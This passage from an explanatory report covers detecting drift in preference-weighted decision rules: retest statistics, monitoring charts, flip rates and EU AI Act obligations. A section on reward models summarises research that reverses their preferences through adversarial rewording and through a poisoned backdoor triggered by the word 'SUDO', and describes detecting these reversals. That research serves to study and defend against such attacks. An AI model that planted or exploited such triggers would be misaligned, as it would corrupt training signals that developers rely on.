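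The direction of the switches is more useful for detecting drift. If preferences and scale are fixed, switches from A to B should be as common as switches from B to A, since both have probability p × (1 − p). In the wind farm survey, 118 choices moved away from the no-cost programme and 96 moved towards it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liebe and colleagues also checked each question separately using Bowker's test for lopsided switching among several options. Three of the 40 questions gave significant results at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two.

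This check misses changes that cancel out, for example when as many people come to favour wind power as turn against it. It also can't distinguish a change of weights from a change of scale. If carelessness lowers everyone's probability of choosing A from 0.8 in the first wave to 0.6 in the second, 32% of people will switch from A to B and only 12% from B to A, even though their weights haven't changed.

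### Asking twice in one sitting

Psychologists who study gambling choices measure the noise directly by asking each important question twice in every session, hidden among similar ones. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, describe this approach, called True and Error theory, in which a person has a definite preference at any moment but sometimes misreads a question or presses the wrong button. If a person answers the same question differently within one short session, the researcher treats the difference as an error. The researcher can then attribute reversals between sessions, beyond what such errors would produce, to real changes in preference.

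Suppose people answer 20% of the repeated questions differently within a session. Between two sessions, a share c of their true preferences reverses. Where the preference has stayed the same, the answers still differ 20% of the time. Where it has reversed, they differ 80% of the time, because an error hides the change in the other 20%. The disagreement between sessions is therefore

0.20 × (1 − c) + 0.80 × c = 0.20 + 0.60c

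If the auditor finds that 26% of answers changed between sessions, c is 0.10, which means that about a tenth of the preferences have reversed.

The estimate depends on people not remembering their earlier answer. If they do, they will repeat it within the session, the error rate will look too low, and the auditor will mistake some noise for change. The model also fits some people better than others, since a doctor who is torn between two patients may not have a definite preference to state incorrectly. Keswani and colleagues asked about six pairs twice in every session, so their data would allow a comparison of reversals within sessions and between them, but their response stability measure combines the two.

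An auditor can also compare reversals over shorter and longer gaps between sessions. Pure noise causes the same number whatever the gap, while gradual changes in preference cause more over longer gaps. Birnbaum and Wan report that earlier gambling experiments found more reversals between sessions that were further apart. In Brouwer and colleagues' water pollution surveys, the match rate was 63% after 6 months, 61% over the 18 months between the two retests, and 59% after two years, which fits gradual change. But fading memory or chance could also explain differences this small.

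### Two changes that look alike in the match rate

A good baseline for matching answers still won't show what kind of change has occurred. In the donor-organ example, halving the scale leaves every ranking the same. But if respondents start to care twice as much about children, the weight of a child rises from 0.30 to 0.60. Patient A still scores 2.0, but patient B now scores 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 and gets the organ.

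The two changes have almost the same effect on the match rate for this pair. The share of answers matching across the two waves would be 52% with no change, 51% with the scale halved, and 49% with the child weight doubled. An auditor could not tell these cases apart by counting matches on one pair in a survey of realistic size.

The difference shows up in how the choice shares move across several pairs. These are the shares the model predicts for the first patient in each pair:

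| Pair | Original weights | Scale halved | Child weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (20 years, no children) against B (10 years, two children) | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| 20 more years, same number of children | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| Two more children, same number of years | 65% | 57% | 77% |

A lower scale pulls every share towards 50%. A higher weight on children affects only pairs where the number of children differs, and it can push a share away from 50%.

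### The Swait-Louviere test

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test that uses this difference. It checks whether multiplying all the weights from one wave by a single number is enough to reconcile them with the weights from the other. Brouwer and colleagues applied it to their three waves, and their first retest, with 304 people, shows how it works.

1. Fit a separate model to each wave and note its log-likelihood. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the choices people actually made, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. Brouwer and colleagues obtained −1287.117 for the original survey and −1305.354 for the retest, which add up to −2592.471.

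2. Combine the two waves and fit one set of weights to both, but let the scale differ between them. The program tries different values for the relative scale and keeps the one that fits best. The log-likelihood was −2594.207.

3. Test whether the weights are equal. The combined model can't fit better than the two separate ones, so the question is whether it fits much worse. The test statistic is twice the loss of fit, 2 × (2594.207 − 2592.471) = 3.47. If the weights are equal apart from scale, the statistic should follow a chi-squared distribution, whose degrees of freedom are the number of parameters saved by combining the waves. Brouwer and colleagues used 11 degrees of freedom and obtained a p-value of 0.98, so the test gave no sign that the weights had changed.

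4. If the weights pass, test whether the scale is equal. Fit the combined model again with the same scale in both waves. Its log-likelihood was −2594.370, and twice the loss of fit from the previous model is 0.33, with one degree of freedom and a p-value of 0.57. There was no sign of a change in scale either.

If the test rejects equal weights at the third step, the auditor should stop, because a change in scale can be measured only if the two waves share a set of weights.

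The test comparing Brouwer and colleagues' separate and combined models should have 9 degrees of freedom, not 11. Each of the two separate models has ten parameters, five for the average weights and five for how much each weight varies between people, which makes 20 in total. The combined model has 11, including the relative scale. With 9 degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.94, so the correction doesn't change the conclusion here, but it could in a closer case.

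A p-value that high may also arise because the test, in its usual form, treats the two waves as if different people had answered them. When the same people answer twice, their lasting tastes influence both sets of weights, which then differ less by chance than they would if different people had answered. This makes a real change harder to detect. Auditors can correct for this by bootstrapping: they repeatedly draw people at random from the panel, keeping each person's answers from both waves together, and refit the models each time. The variation in the results shows how much the weights would differ by chance.

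Few health researchers check for differences in scale. *Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity in Healthcare-Related Discrete Choice Experiments* (Wright, Vass, Sim and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies published up to early 2016 and found 278 that compared the preferences of different groups. Only 18% of these discussed scale, 7% used a formal method to account for it between groups, and 1% used the Swait-Louviere test. About 20 studies tested for a difference in scale, and 65% of them found one. Researchers may be more likely to test when they suspect a difference, so the proportion among the other studies could be lower. Even so, some published differences in preference between groups are probably differences in how carefully people answered.

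### Stable weights with unstable values, and the reverse

Economists often turn weights into willingness to pay, a rate of substitution with money as one of the attributes. They divide the weight of an improvement by the weight of its price, which cancels out scale. Even so, Brouwer and colleagues found that willingness to pay was often unstable when the weights passed the Swait-Louviere test. The table gives their five comparisons, with willingness to pay in Swiss francs per household per year for reducing the environmental risk to a low level nationwide.

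| People | Waves compared | Statistic for equal weights | p (11 degrees of freedom) | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 | Original and 6 months | 3.47 | 0.98 | 106 → 141 |
| 245 | Original and 2 years | 7.48 | 0.76 | 107 → 87 |
| 131 | Original and 6 months | 21.77 | 0.03 | 103 → 77 |
| 131 | Original and 2 years | 15.27 | 0.17 | 103 → 87 |
| 131 | 6 months and 2 years | 13.58 | 0.26 | 77 → 87 |

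The second statistic is a recalculation. Brouwer and colleagues give 10.30, but in their published figures the model with equal scales fits better than the model that lets the scales differ, which is impossible. They appear to have swapped the two columns. After this correction, the third comparison is still the only one significant at the 5% level, with 9 degrees of freedom.

Brouwer and colleagues conclude that the weights were mostly stable but willingness to pay was not. One reason this can happen is that the test of weights covers all ten parameters at once, so it can miss a change in one when the other nine stay the same. Willingness to pay depends on only a few parameters and is especially sensitive to the price weight, which is its denominator. In the models fitted to everyone who answered each wave, the combined weight of the improvement rose slightly, from 1.58 to 1.64 and then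 1.76, while the price weight rose from 0.013 to 0.015 and then 0.020. Dividing the improvement weight by the price weight gives a willingness to pay of roughly 121, 109 and 88 francs, so the fall comes entirely from people appearing more sensitive to price.

Willingness to pay may also have changed less than the tests suggest. Over the same six months, it rose by a third among the 304 people but fell by a quarter among the 131, who were all part of the larger group. If these figures were simple averages, willingness to pay among the other 173 people would have had to rise by about 80 francs. The published tests also seem to understate the uncertainty. The change from 77 to 87 francs has a test statistic of 20, which would normally be overwhelming evidence, yet each value's 95% confidence interval is about 54 francs wide. Only the rise among the 304 would be statistically significant based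 on the published intervals, if the waves are treated as independent.

Liebe and colleagues found the opposite. Their test decisively rejected equal weights, with a statistic of 75.40 even when the scale could differ. But only one of their eight willingness-to-pay values changed significantly, the monthly amount people would pay to keep turbines 1,500 metres from homes instead of 750, which fell from €1.90 to €0.93.

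Part of the explanation is that willingness to pay doesn't depend on every parameter the test covers. The parameter that changed most was the constant for the no-cost programme, which fell from −0.30 to −1.41. It measures how much people favour or avoid that programme for reasons other than its listed attributes, and it isn't used to calculate willingness to pay for keeping turbines further away.

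The constant can't account for a statistic of 75, though. None of the eleven estimates differs between the waves by as much as two standard errors. The squared differences, each divided by its variance, sum to about 11, which is what chance would produce with eleven estimates. This sum ignores correlations between the estimates, but these are unlikely to explain the gap between 11 and 75.

The more likely cause is that the combined model seems to assume each person's general leaning towards or away from the no-cost programme stays the same in both waves. It estimates the spread of these leanings at 2.92, well below the separate models' estimates of 3.76 and 4.47, as would happen if some people changed sides. The test would then have detected individuals moving in opposite directions, with little effect on the average weights. That would matter for a tool that advises each doctor based on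 their own past choices, but much less for a rule that uses one set of average weights.

Liebe and colleagues also report that scale rose by a factor of 1.08, which they interpret as a small learning effect. Their results don't support this, because letting the scale differ raises the log-likelihood by only 0.18 (test statistic 0.36, p-value about 0.55). The t-value of 7.49 they give for the change appears to test whether the factor differs from zero, but it should test whether the factor differs from one, since a factor of one means no change.

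### How many answers are enough

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether disagreement has risen from 20%, the rate within a session, to 30% between waves. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a test at the 5% level. The number of repeated answers needed for each of the two rates is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 answers for each rate, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

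The formula assumes the answers are independent, but some people are more consistent than others, so ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of ten people. The required number of answers is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of repeated questions per person and r is the correlation between one person's results on different questions. Brouwer and colleagues' analysis of who repeated their choices implies a correlation of roughly 0.2. With six repeated questions per person, the factor is 2, and the auditor needs about 580 answers from nearly 100 people.

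This is a serious problem for small expert groups. If the 15 doctors in the first Groningen study all repeated their 35 scenarios, they would provide 525 pairs of answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 7.8, so those pairs would be worth only about 67 independent ones. The loss is smaller when the same doctors provide both rates, because each doctor is then compared with themselves. It also matters less if the auditor only wants to know about those 15 doctors, not doctors in general.

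These numbers apply to match rates. For a test of weights, simulation is the simplest approach. The auditor generates one wave of answers from the original weights and the other from altered weights, for instance with the child weight doubled, then runs the Swait-Louviere test on the two waves. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often the planned survey would detect a change of that size. If it would detect the change only 30% of the time, the survey needs more people or better questions.

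### Showing that preferences have stayed the same

A test may find no significant change only because it had too few answers. Brouwer and colleagues ran a choice experiment and also asked people directly for the most they would pay. Among the 69 people whose direct answers they could compare across all three waves, the average fell by 18% in two years, from 103 to 84 francs. The drop was not statistically significant, and they describe these values as stable. They describe the values from the choice experiment as unstable, although those fell by only 15%.

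Overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence of stability for the same reason. Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh surveyed visitors to a New Zealand peninsula three times, three months apart, about protecting its beaches from erosion (*Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*). Willingness to pay for restoring sand dunes was $88 a year in the first wave and $32 in the second. The confidence intervals overlap, but they run from −$132 to $307 and from −$89 to $153, which is so wide that they would overlap after almost any plausible change.

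An equivalence test reverses the usual question. The auditor first decides how large a change would be too small to matter, and the test then has to show that the real change is smaller than that. With the usual 5% standard, this means that the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely within the acceptable range. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the range.)

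In the donor-organ example, a child originally counts as much as three years of life, and patient B moves ahead once a child counts for more than five. Suppose the auditor decides in advance that anything from two to four years is acceptable. If the retest gives 3.2 years with an interval from 2.6 to 3.8, the auditor can report that the rate of substitution has stayed within the acceptable range. If it gives 3.2 years with an interval from 1.2 to 5.6, the change from three is not significant, but the data are compatible with a change that would give the organ to patient B, so the auditor has to report that the retest was inconclusive.

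Brouwer and colleagues' choice experiment is inconclusive about whether preferences changed. Among the 131 people, estimated willingness to pay fell by 16 francs over two years. If we treat the waves as independent, the 90% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 50 francs to a rise of about 18, which includes both no change and a fall of almost half.

The effect of a change in a weight depends on how many real cases are close calls, so the auditor should base the acceptable range of change on how many decisions would come out differently. The auditor must also set the range before seeing the results, since any rule would pass if the range were wide enough. Narrow ranges require large surveys. For example, showing that a disagreement rate of 20% has changed by less than 5 percentage points takes about 1,100 independent answers for each rate, even if the rate hasn't changed at all.

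### The same people or a fresh sample

An auditor can retest the original respondents or survey new people from the same population. Only retesting can show whether individuals changed their minds. It also lets the auditor compare each person's new answers with their earlier ones, which removes much of the variation between people and makes changes easier to detect.

Panels lose people between waves, however. Matthews and colleagues started with 1,059 people, and 387 completed all three waves. Those who return may differ in ways that the usual background questions miss. Using a direct question about payment, Brouwer and colleagues found that people who were more likely to return tended to be willing to pay less, even after accounting for age, sex, income and similar characteristics. But they found no significant difference between the choice experiment weights of the returners and those of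 the whole original sample.

People's certainty about their choices may matter more than their background. In Matthews and colleagues' survey, a likelihood ratio test on the full sample of 387 people rejected equal weights across the three waves, even when the scale could differ between waves. The statistic was about 121. For the 180 people who said in the first wave that they were sure of their choices, it was 26, which was not significant. The smaller sample doesn't explain the difference, since reducing 121 in proportion to sample size would still give 56. If uncertain people are also the first to drop out, a panel's preferences will look more stable than those of the population it came from.

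A panel also misses people who joined the population later, such as the replacements for specialists who have retired.

A fresh sample includes newcomers, and nobody in it remembers the earlier questions. But if it yields different preference weights from the original sample, the auditor can't tell whether people changed their minds or the survey reached different people. Bliem and colleagues surveyed 506 people about river restoration in Austria in 2007 and 410 others a year later. Liebe and colleagues say the study found no remarkable differences in willingness to pay, while Matthews and colleagues point out that some values differed by as much as 39%. With separate samples, differences of that size can come from sampling alone.

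The best design surveys a panel and a fresh sample at the same time. If the weights have shifted in the same way in both, people have probably changed their minds. If only the fresh sample's weights have changed, it is more likely that the population has changed or that dropout has left the panel unrepresentative. If only the panel's weights have changed, practice with the survey may be the cause, since the fresh sample is answering for the first time.

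Small professions may not have enough people for a fresh sample. The national newborn-surgery study invited specialists from all the Dutch centres, so a second sample would consist largely of people who had already answered or declined. The auditor can then retest everyone who is still working, survey newcomers when they join, and report the two sets of weights separately.

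## How is drift detected while the rule is in use?

A retest shows whether preferences had changed by the day it was run. Between retests, the organisation that runs the rule needs a way to tell when another retest is due.

Software teams usually monitor a deployed model by comparing the incoming data with the data it was fitted to, and its predictions with what later happens. A bank, for instance, can check predicted loan defaults against actual ones. These checks don't cover preference weights. The donor-organ rule calculates each decision from its weights, so if people come to think that a child should count as much as six years of life instead of three, the log of decisions won't show the change. A hospital can find out whether patient A really gained 20 years, but only a new judgment from a person can show whether A should have had the organ instead of B.

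### Changed cases and changed judgments

An auditor can detect a change in case mix from the inputs alone. The auditor checks whether patients now stand to gain more years on average, whether fewer of them have children, how many fields are blank, and how many cases lie outside the range that the survey respondents judged. These checks cannot detect a change in preferences, because it does not affect any of these figures.

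The two kinds of drift are harder to separate once people start judging cases, because the case mix affects how often they disagree with the rule. In the donor-organ example, people go against the rule in about 40% of close cases, where the patients' scores differ by 0.4, and in about 12% of clear cases, where they differ by 2.0. If 29% of cases are close and the rest are clear, people will disagree with the rule 20% of the time. If the share of close cases rises to 64%, they will disagree 30% of the time, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

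To correct for changes in the case mix, the auditor can use the fitted model to calculate the expected disagreement for each case, then monitor the difference between actual and expected disagreement. The auditor can also include the same few cases in every batch, with the details disguised, because a change in the case mix can't raise disagreement on those cases.

### Overrides, appeals and panels

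The easiest source of new judgments is the staff who use the rule. The software can log each time a doctor overrides a recommendation. A rising override rate may mean that doctors' priorities have moved away from the rule's weights.

But doctors may also defer to the rule. Suppose they privately disagree with 20% of recommendations and override half of those, for an override rate of 10%. A few years later they disagree with 30%, but they have grown used to the software and override only a third of those, so the override rate is still 10%. Deference can therefore hide a large change in preferences. It is likely to grow the longer the rule is in use, and so is the chance of drift.

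Overrides can also rise for reasons unrelated to preferences, such as when a doctor knows something that isn't in the record or no operating theatre is free. The software can prompt doctors to choose from at least three reasons: the record is wrong, the rule leaves out something important, or they would weigh the same facts differently. Only the last is direct evidence about the weights, but if doctors keep choosing the second, a new attribute may have started to matter.

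Appeals come from patients and families, whose views the staff may not share. They are a very selective sample, because people appeal when they have lost, know that a rule was involved, and have the time and confidence to complain. A patient who gains from an outdated weight has no reason to appeal. A newspaper story or a simpler form may also cause a jump in the number of appeals. Appeals are more useful for their content than for their number, since they may describe a consideration that nobody thought of when designing the rule.

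The best way to detect drift is to have a standing panel judge a random sample of real cases without seeing the rule's answer or the patient's outcome. The panel should come from the same population as the people who set the weights. The sample should be random because overridden or appealed cases are unusual by definition. At two minutes a case, 100 cases take a little over three hours in total, or about 20 minutes per person if split among a panel of ten.

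A panel has its own biases. Its members work from a written file and bear no responsibility for the result, so they may judge differently from a doctor at the bedside. They may get tired of the task or remember the repeated cases. Members who work with the rule every day may have absorbed its priorities, so it can influence them even when its answer is hidden. The auditor can check for this by including some members who don't use the rule and comparing the two groups. Replacing a few members each year also lets the auditor compare how newcomers and veterans judge the same batch.

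If a panel is too expensive, the software could ask staff, in a small random share of cases, to record their own judgment before it shows the recommendation. This removes the recommendation's immediate influence, but not the habits staff have formed by using the rule.

### A running total of disagreement

A panel's results will vary from one batch to the next by chance. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which engineers developed for quality control in factories, adds up small excesses until they are too large to ignore. The auditor chooses three numbers: the expected disagreement, an allowance for unimportant variation, and an alarm level. After each batch,

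new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + observed disagreement − expected disagreement − allowance)

Suppose the expected disagreement is 20%, the allowance is 5 percentage points and the alarm level is 20 points. A batch adds to the total only if its disagreement exceeds 25%. If the first two batches show 22% and 18% disagreement, the total stays at zero. Preferences then change, and the next four batches show 31%, 27%, 33% and 29%. The total rises to 6, 8, 16 and then 20, which raises the alarm. Disagreement of 30% adds an average of 5 points per batch, so the alarm comes after about four batches.

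With 100 cases in a batch, the standard error of the disagreement rate is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A single batch at 27% is therefore weak evidence of anything. The auditor can make the chart more sensitive by lowering the allowance or the alarm level, at the price of more false alarms. These approximate figures compare three versions of the chart with a simpler rule that looks at each batch separately:

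| Alarm rule | Average delay after a rise to 30% | Average delay after a rise to 25% | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance 5, alarm level 20 | 4.5 batches | 30 batches | over 70,000 batches |
| Allowance 5, alarm level 10 | 2.5 batches | 11 batches | 1,000 batches |
| Allowance 2.5, alarm level 20 | 3 batches | 8 batches | over 1,000 batches |
| Any single batch at 30% or more | 2 batches | 7 batches | 90 batches |

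With monthly batches, 1,000 batches take more than 80 years, so the original settings are more cautious than most organisations need. Halving the alarm level would save two months. The original settings are also poor at detecting a rise to 25%, because the allowance cancels the whole increase and the total can reach the alarm level only by chance.

The false alarm figures depend on an accurate estimate of the expected disagreement rate. If the panel's true rate without any drift is 24%, the chart with an alarm level of 20 gives a false alarm about every 100 batches, and the chart with a level of 10 gives one about every 20. An auditor who estimated the expected rate from one batch of 100 could easily be off by 4 points. Several batches from the rule's first months would give a better estimate, provided preferences hadn't already changed since the survey.

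The figures also hold only if the judgments are independent. If each batch is judged by ten new people, with ten cases each, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 4 points to 6.7. A fixed panel avoids most of this extra variation because its members' lasting habits are already part of the expected rate.

An alarm shows that disagreement has risen, but not why. The panel may have changed its priorities or started answering carelessly, or the cases may have become harder in a way the correction missed. The auditor can look first at the repeated cases, then at how often panel members contradict themselves on cases that appear twice in one batch. The auditor can also fit new weights to the panel's answers and use the Swait-Louviere test to compare these with the original weights. But four batches give only 400 answers, which may be too few to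 show which weight has changed.

### Letting the data set the window

CUSUM needs an expected rate and works best when the auditor knows roughly how large a change to look for. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, needs neither. It keeps a window of recent results, which here record whether each judgment agreed with the rule. As results arrive, it splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares their disagreement rates. If the rates differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part and reports a change. Otherwise the window grows, and the estimate of the disagreement rate becomes more precise.

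In the original version, the threshold for a window of n results is

√[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The older part has n₀ results and the newer part has n₁. The auditor chooses δ, which limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. With 400 results in each part and δ at 0.05, the threshold is about 17 percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 30% would go undetected. Detecting this rise reliably would take over 1,200 results in each part. CUSUM detects it after about 450 new judgments because the auditor sets it up in advance for the expected change.

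ADWIN therefore suits settings with thousands of judgments, such as an online service that asks users to rate its output. CUSUM is better for a panel that judges 100 cases a month. The same program can also monitor case mix without extra work for the panel, because every case includes an input such as the number of years gained.

### How many decisions would change

After refitting the weights, the auditor runs a set of recent cases through both the deployed rule and the refitted one. The flip rate is the share of decisions that differ between the two.

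Suppose a retest shows that a child now counts as much as six years of life instead of three, and the survey was large enough to put the change beyond doubt. In 900 of the last 1,000 decisions, the two patients had the same number of children, so the weight on children made no difference. In another 85, the patient with more children would also have gained more years, or the gap in years was too small or too large for the new weight to change the decision. In the remaining 15, the patient with fewer children would have gained between three and six extra years for each extra child the other patient had. Doubling the weight reverses only those 15 decisions, a flip rate of 1.5%.

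A very small change in a weight can also flip many decisions. Suppose the hospital records gains in whole years, and in 12% of decisions one patient has one more child while the other would gain exactly three more years. Their scores tie, so the rule gives the organ to whoever has waited longer, which favours the patient with the extra child half the time. If the weight of a child rises from 0.300 to 0.301, that patient wins every time, and 6% of all decisions flip. No survey of realistic size could detect this change in the weight.

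A change in scale can also flip decisions if the rule compares a predicted percentage with a fixed cutoff, as the newborn-surgery model does. If the model predicts that 80% of experts would advise surgery and the scale then halves, the prediction falls to 67%. That is below one version's 76% cutoff, so the advice changes even though the experts' priorities haven't.

Refitted weights never exactly match the old ones, so the flip rate will rarely be zero even if preferences are stable. A flip rate of 10% after a refit to only 60 answers would mean little, since Boerstler and colleagues simulated a perfectly consistent respondent and the models fitted to its answers disagreed more often than that. The auditor can estimate the flip rate to expect from chance by bootstrapping the original survey and counting how many decisions flip each time. The flip rate is also uncertain when there are few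 real cases. The two versions of the newborn-surgery model gave different advice for 4 of 40 babies, a flip rate of 10% with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 24%.

A flip rate also counts all changed decisions equally. Fifteen changes in 1,000 may be tolerable if they are scattered, but much less so if they all go against patients without children, as they would in the first example. The auditor should report who gains and who loses along with the total.

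### Reward models

The logit model also underlies reward models, the learned scorers that developers use to train language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit the reward model so that the difference between the two scores predicts which answer people prefer. Because a neural network calculates each score from the text, instead of using a short list of attributes and weights, an auditor can't read a rate of substitution from the model and has to test the model with comparisons.

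These tests can fail even when nobody's preferences have changed. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes attempts to reverse the preferences of four reward models without changing what the answers mean. The researchers started with pairs that the model had ranked correctly. In one method, they found the words that most affected each score, had GPT-4o reword the answers in those places, and repeated this until the ranking reversed. In another, they added a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. They also tested a model trained on deliberately corrupted data, so that inserting the word "SUDO" into the prompt could reverse its preference.

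The rewording method doesn't show how often an ordinary paraphrase would reverse a preference, because the researchers searched until they found one that did. Some of the changes also arguably alter the meaning. In one example, a sympathetic reply to someone who drinks to feel better becomes a breezier one that begins with "Wow", and a human judge might well like it less. A warning that an answer may be harmful may also change the meaning, since it makes a claim about the answer. Even so, reversals caused by swapping synonyms suggest that a reward model's preferences depend partly on wording that people would ignore.

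The researchers then looked for signs of the problem inside the models, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. A classifier trained on these features distinguished reworded from original harmlessness pairs with 92% to 95% accuracy, compared with 51% to 56% for a classifier that used the raw activity. Repairing the rankings was harder. The better of two methods restored the correct preference in 30% to 65% of the reworded harmlessness pairs, depending on the model, but also made some correct rankings wrong.

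The scorer needs its own test-retest check. If a reward model's scores start to diverge from a panel's judgments after the answers change in writing style, the panel's preferences may not have changed. Scoring several paraphrases of the same answers, and asking the panel to judge some of them too, would help show whether the panel's preferences have shifted or the model's scores depend on wording.

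Good results on a model's own test data don't rule out drift either. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied strong reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels. They trained the models on one dataset of human preferences and tested them on others about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. With a training method they designed to transfer better, one strong model beat its weak teacher by 0.33 percentage points on the original dataset but did 2.61 points worse than the teacher on another. The datasets differ in prompts, annotators and instructions, so the test resembles applying a rule to a new population with a new case mix. It doesn't show what happens as one population's preferences change over time.

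### Methods that update themselves

Some researchers have built methods that update a model as preferences change, which assumes that the model ought to follow them. The simplest approach is to give recent choices more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt a standard way of training language models on human choices so that each choice counts less as it ages. At time T, a choice made at time t has the weight

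γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If time runs in months and γ is 0.9, last month's choices count in full and those from a year earlier count for 28%. As γ approaches 1, the method turns back into the ordinary one.

Discounting limits how much the rule can learn from older choices. With γ at 0.9, even an endless history has no more total weight than ten months of fresh choices. That may be enough for a company that collects thousands of comparisons a day, but a panel that judges 100 cases a month would never have more than the equivalent of 1,000 answers. If preferences are stable, the discount makes the fitted weights less precise by reducing the influence of older answers that are still valid.

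It also treats every attribute alike, although people may change their minds about one thing and not another. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose forgetting only what is out of date. Their program chooses which of several language model replies to show a user, who then rates it. The program keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When an error is larger than that average, the program becomes less certain about the features of the reply that led to the error, but not about other features. It then tries more of the replies it is uncertain about.

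They tested it on real ratings from a group of 1,500 people, but they simulated the drift by inverting the ratings of some users, so that each of these users' favourite replies became the worst. These are the average ratings that four methods achieved, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | Updated, always picks the predicted best | Never updated | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
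| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When three quarters of users had reversed their tastes, the model that was never updated did worse than picking replies at random. When half the users had reversed their tastes, the best method that used a fixed window of recent data scored 0.560, well behind PEARL. Without drift, PEARL scored 0.681 and the simple updated method scored 0.684, so selective forgetting lowered the score by only 0.003.

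The test supports the central idea less than it appears to, because it inverts all of a user's ratings, whereas the method is meant for people who change one taste and keep the rest. Real drift is also unlikely to turn anyone's favourite into their least favourite suddenly, although PEARL kept most of its lead when the change was gradual.

Two other methods track preferences that change during use. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) summarises product reviews for individual shoppers, using a set of weights for each shopper on topics such as durability and value for money. When a shopper gives a summary a higher score than usual, the program raises the weights of the topics it covered, and it lowers them after a lower score. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) considers an agent whose instructions about priorities may be out of date. The agent estimates the current priorities from its recent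 history and combines this estimate with the instructions, relying more on the estimate when it is more certain.

The evidence that any of these four methods can follow drift comes from simulations. Son and colleagues built their drifting datasets by switching between groups of respondents or between two existing reward models used as judges. Roy and colleagues simulated the feedback in their tests of adaptation. In their study with people, participants preferred the tailored summaries in 69.9% of comparisons, but the study didn't test whether the program could follow a change of mind. Bui and Huynh generated drift with a formula that moves the priorities part of the way towards a randomly drawn set at each step. These simulations show that the methods can recover from the kinds of change the researchers built in, but they can't show how fast or in what pattern real preferences change, which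 a good setting for γ depends on.

PEARL and PREFER also need a rating after each output, which an organ allocation rule never gets. PEARL learns partly by showing users replies that may not be the best available. A transplant service doing the same would give an organ to the lower-scoring patient to see how people react. A panel that judges past cases can provide this feedback without experimenting on patients.

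### What the law requires

The main European law on the subject is the EU AI Act. Article 72 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks (2024 text, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*, 2024). Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on each AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements.

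In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed when the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems take effect. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. These dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amendment also removed the obligation to follow a European Commission template for the monitoring plan.

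Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, providers of AI in one group of Annex I products have had to monitor their systems and report serious incidents since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify those products as high-risk, and most of the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check, don't apply until August 2028. Until then, there seems to be little that these providers could usefully check under Article 72.

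The Act covers a preference-based rule only if the rule is an AI system as the Act defines it, and a fixed formula with a dozen weights may not qualify. The European Commission has published separate guidelines on that definition. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists some systems that control access to essential public and private services among the high-risk uses, and a tool that decides who gets treatment could be one of them. Such a tool could also count as a medical device.

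The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the requirements start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended article doesn't settle whether refitting the weights counts as a significant design change. If it does, a private provider could stay outside the Act by keeping the old weights, which is the opposite of what an auditor would want.

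Even where Article 72 applies, it covers performance and continued compliance and doesn't mention preferences. A rule can meet technical standards for accuracy while its weights reflect priorities that people no longer hold. Some of the Act's other requirements are more relevant. The 2024 text requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. It also requires safeguards against feedback loops in systems that keep learning, which would matter for a rule refitted to the decisions of staff who defer to it. Neither provision requires anyone to ask the original respondents, or a similar panel, whether they would still make the same choices. A provider can add that check to its monitoring plan, but would have to decide for itself how much disagreement calls for action.

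## How long did the UK's health-state values stay valid?

In 1993, interviewers asked about 3,400 people in the UK how they would trade length of life against quality of life. Researchers fitted a scoring formula to the answers. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service in England, used that formula for more than two decades. In August 2026 it switched to a formula fitted to interviews from 2023. The switch changes the estimated benefit of some treatments by more than a third. It is hard to say how much of this reflects changed preferences, because the questionnaire, the interview and the statistical model also changed.

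### From a questionnaire to a decision

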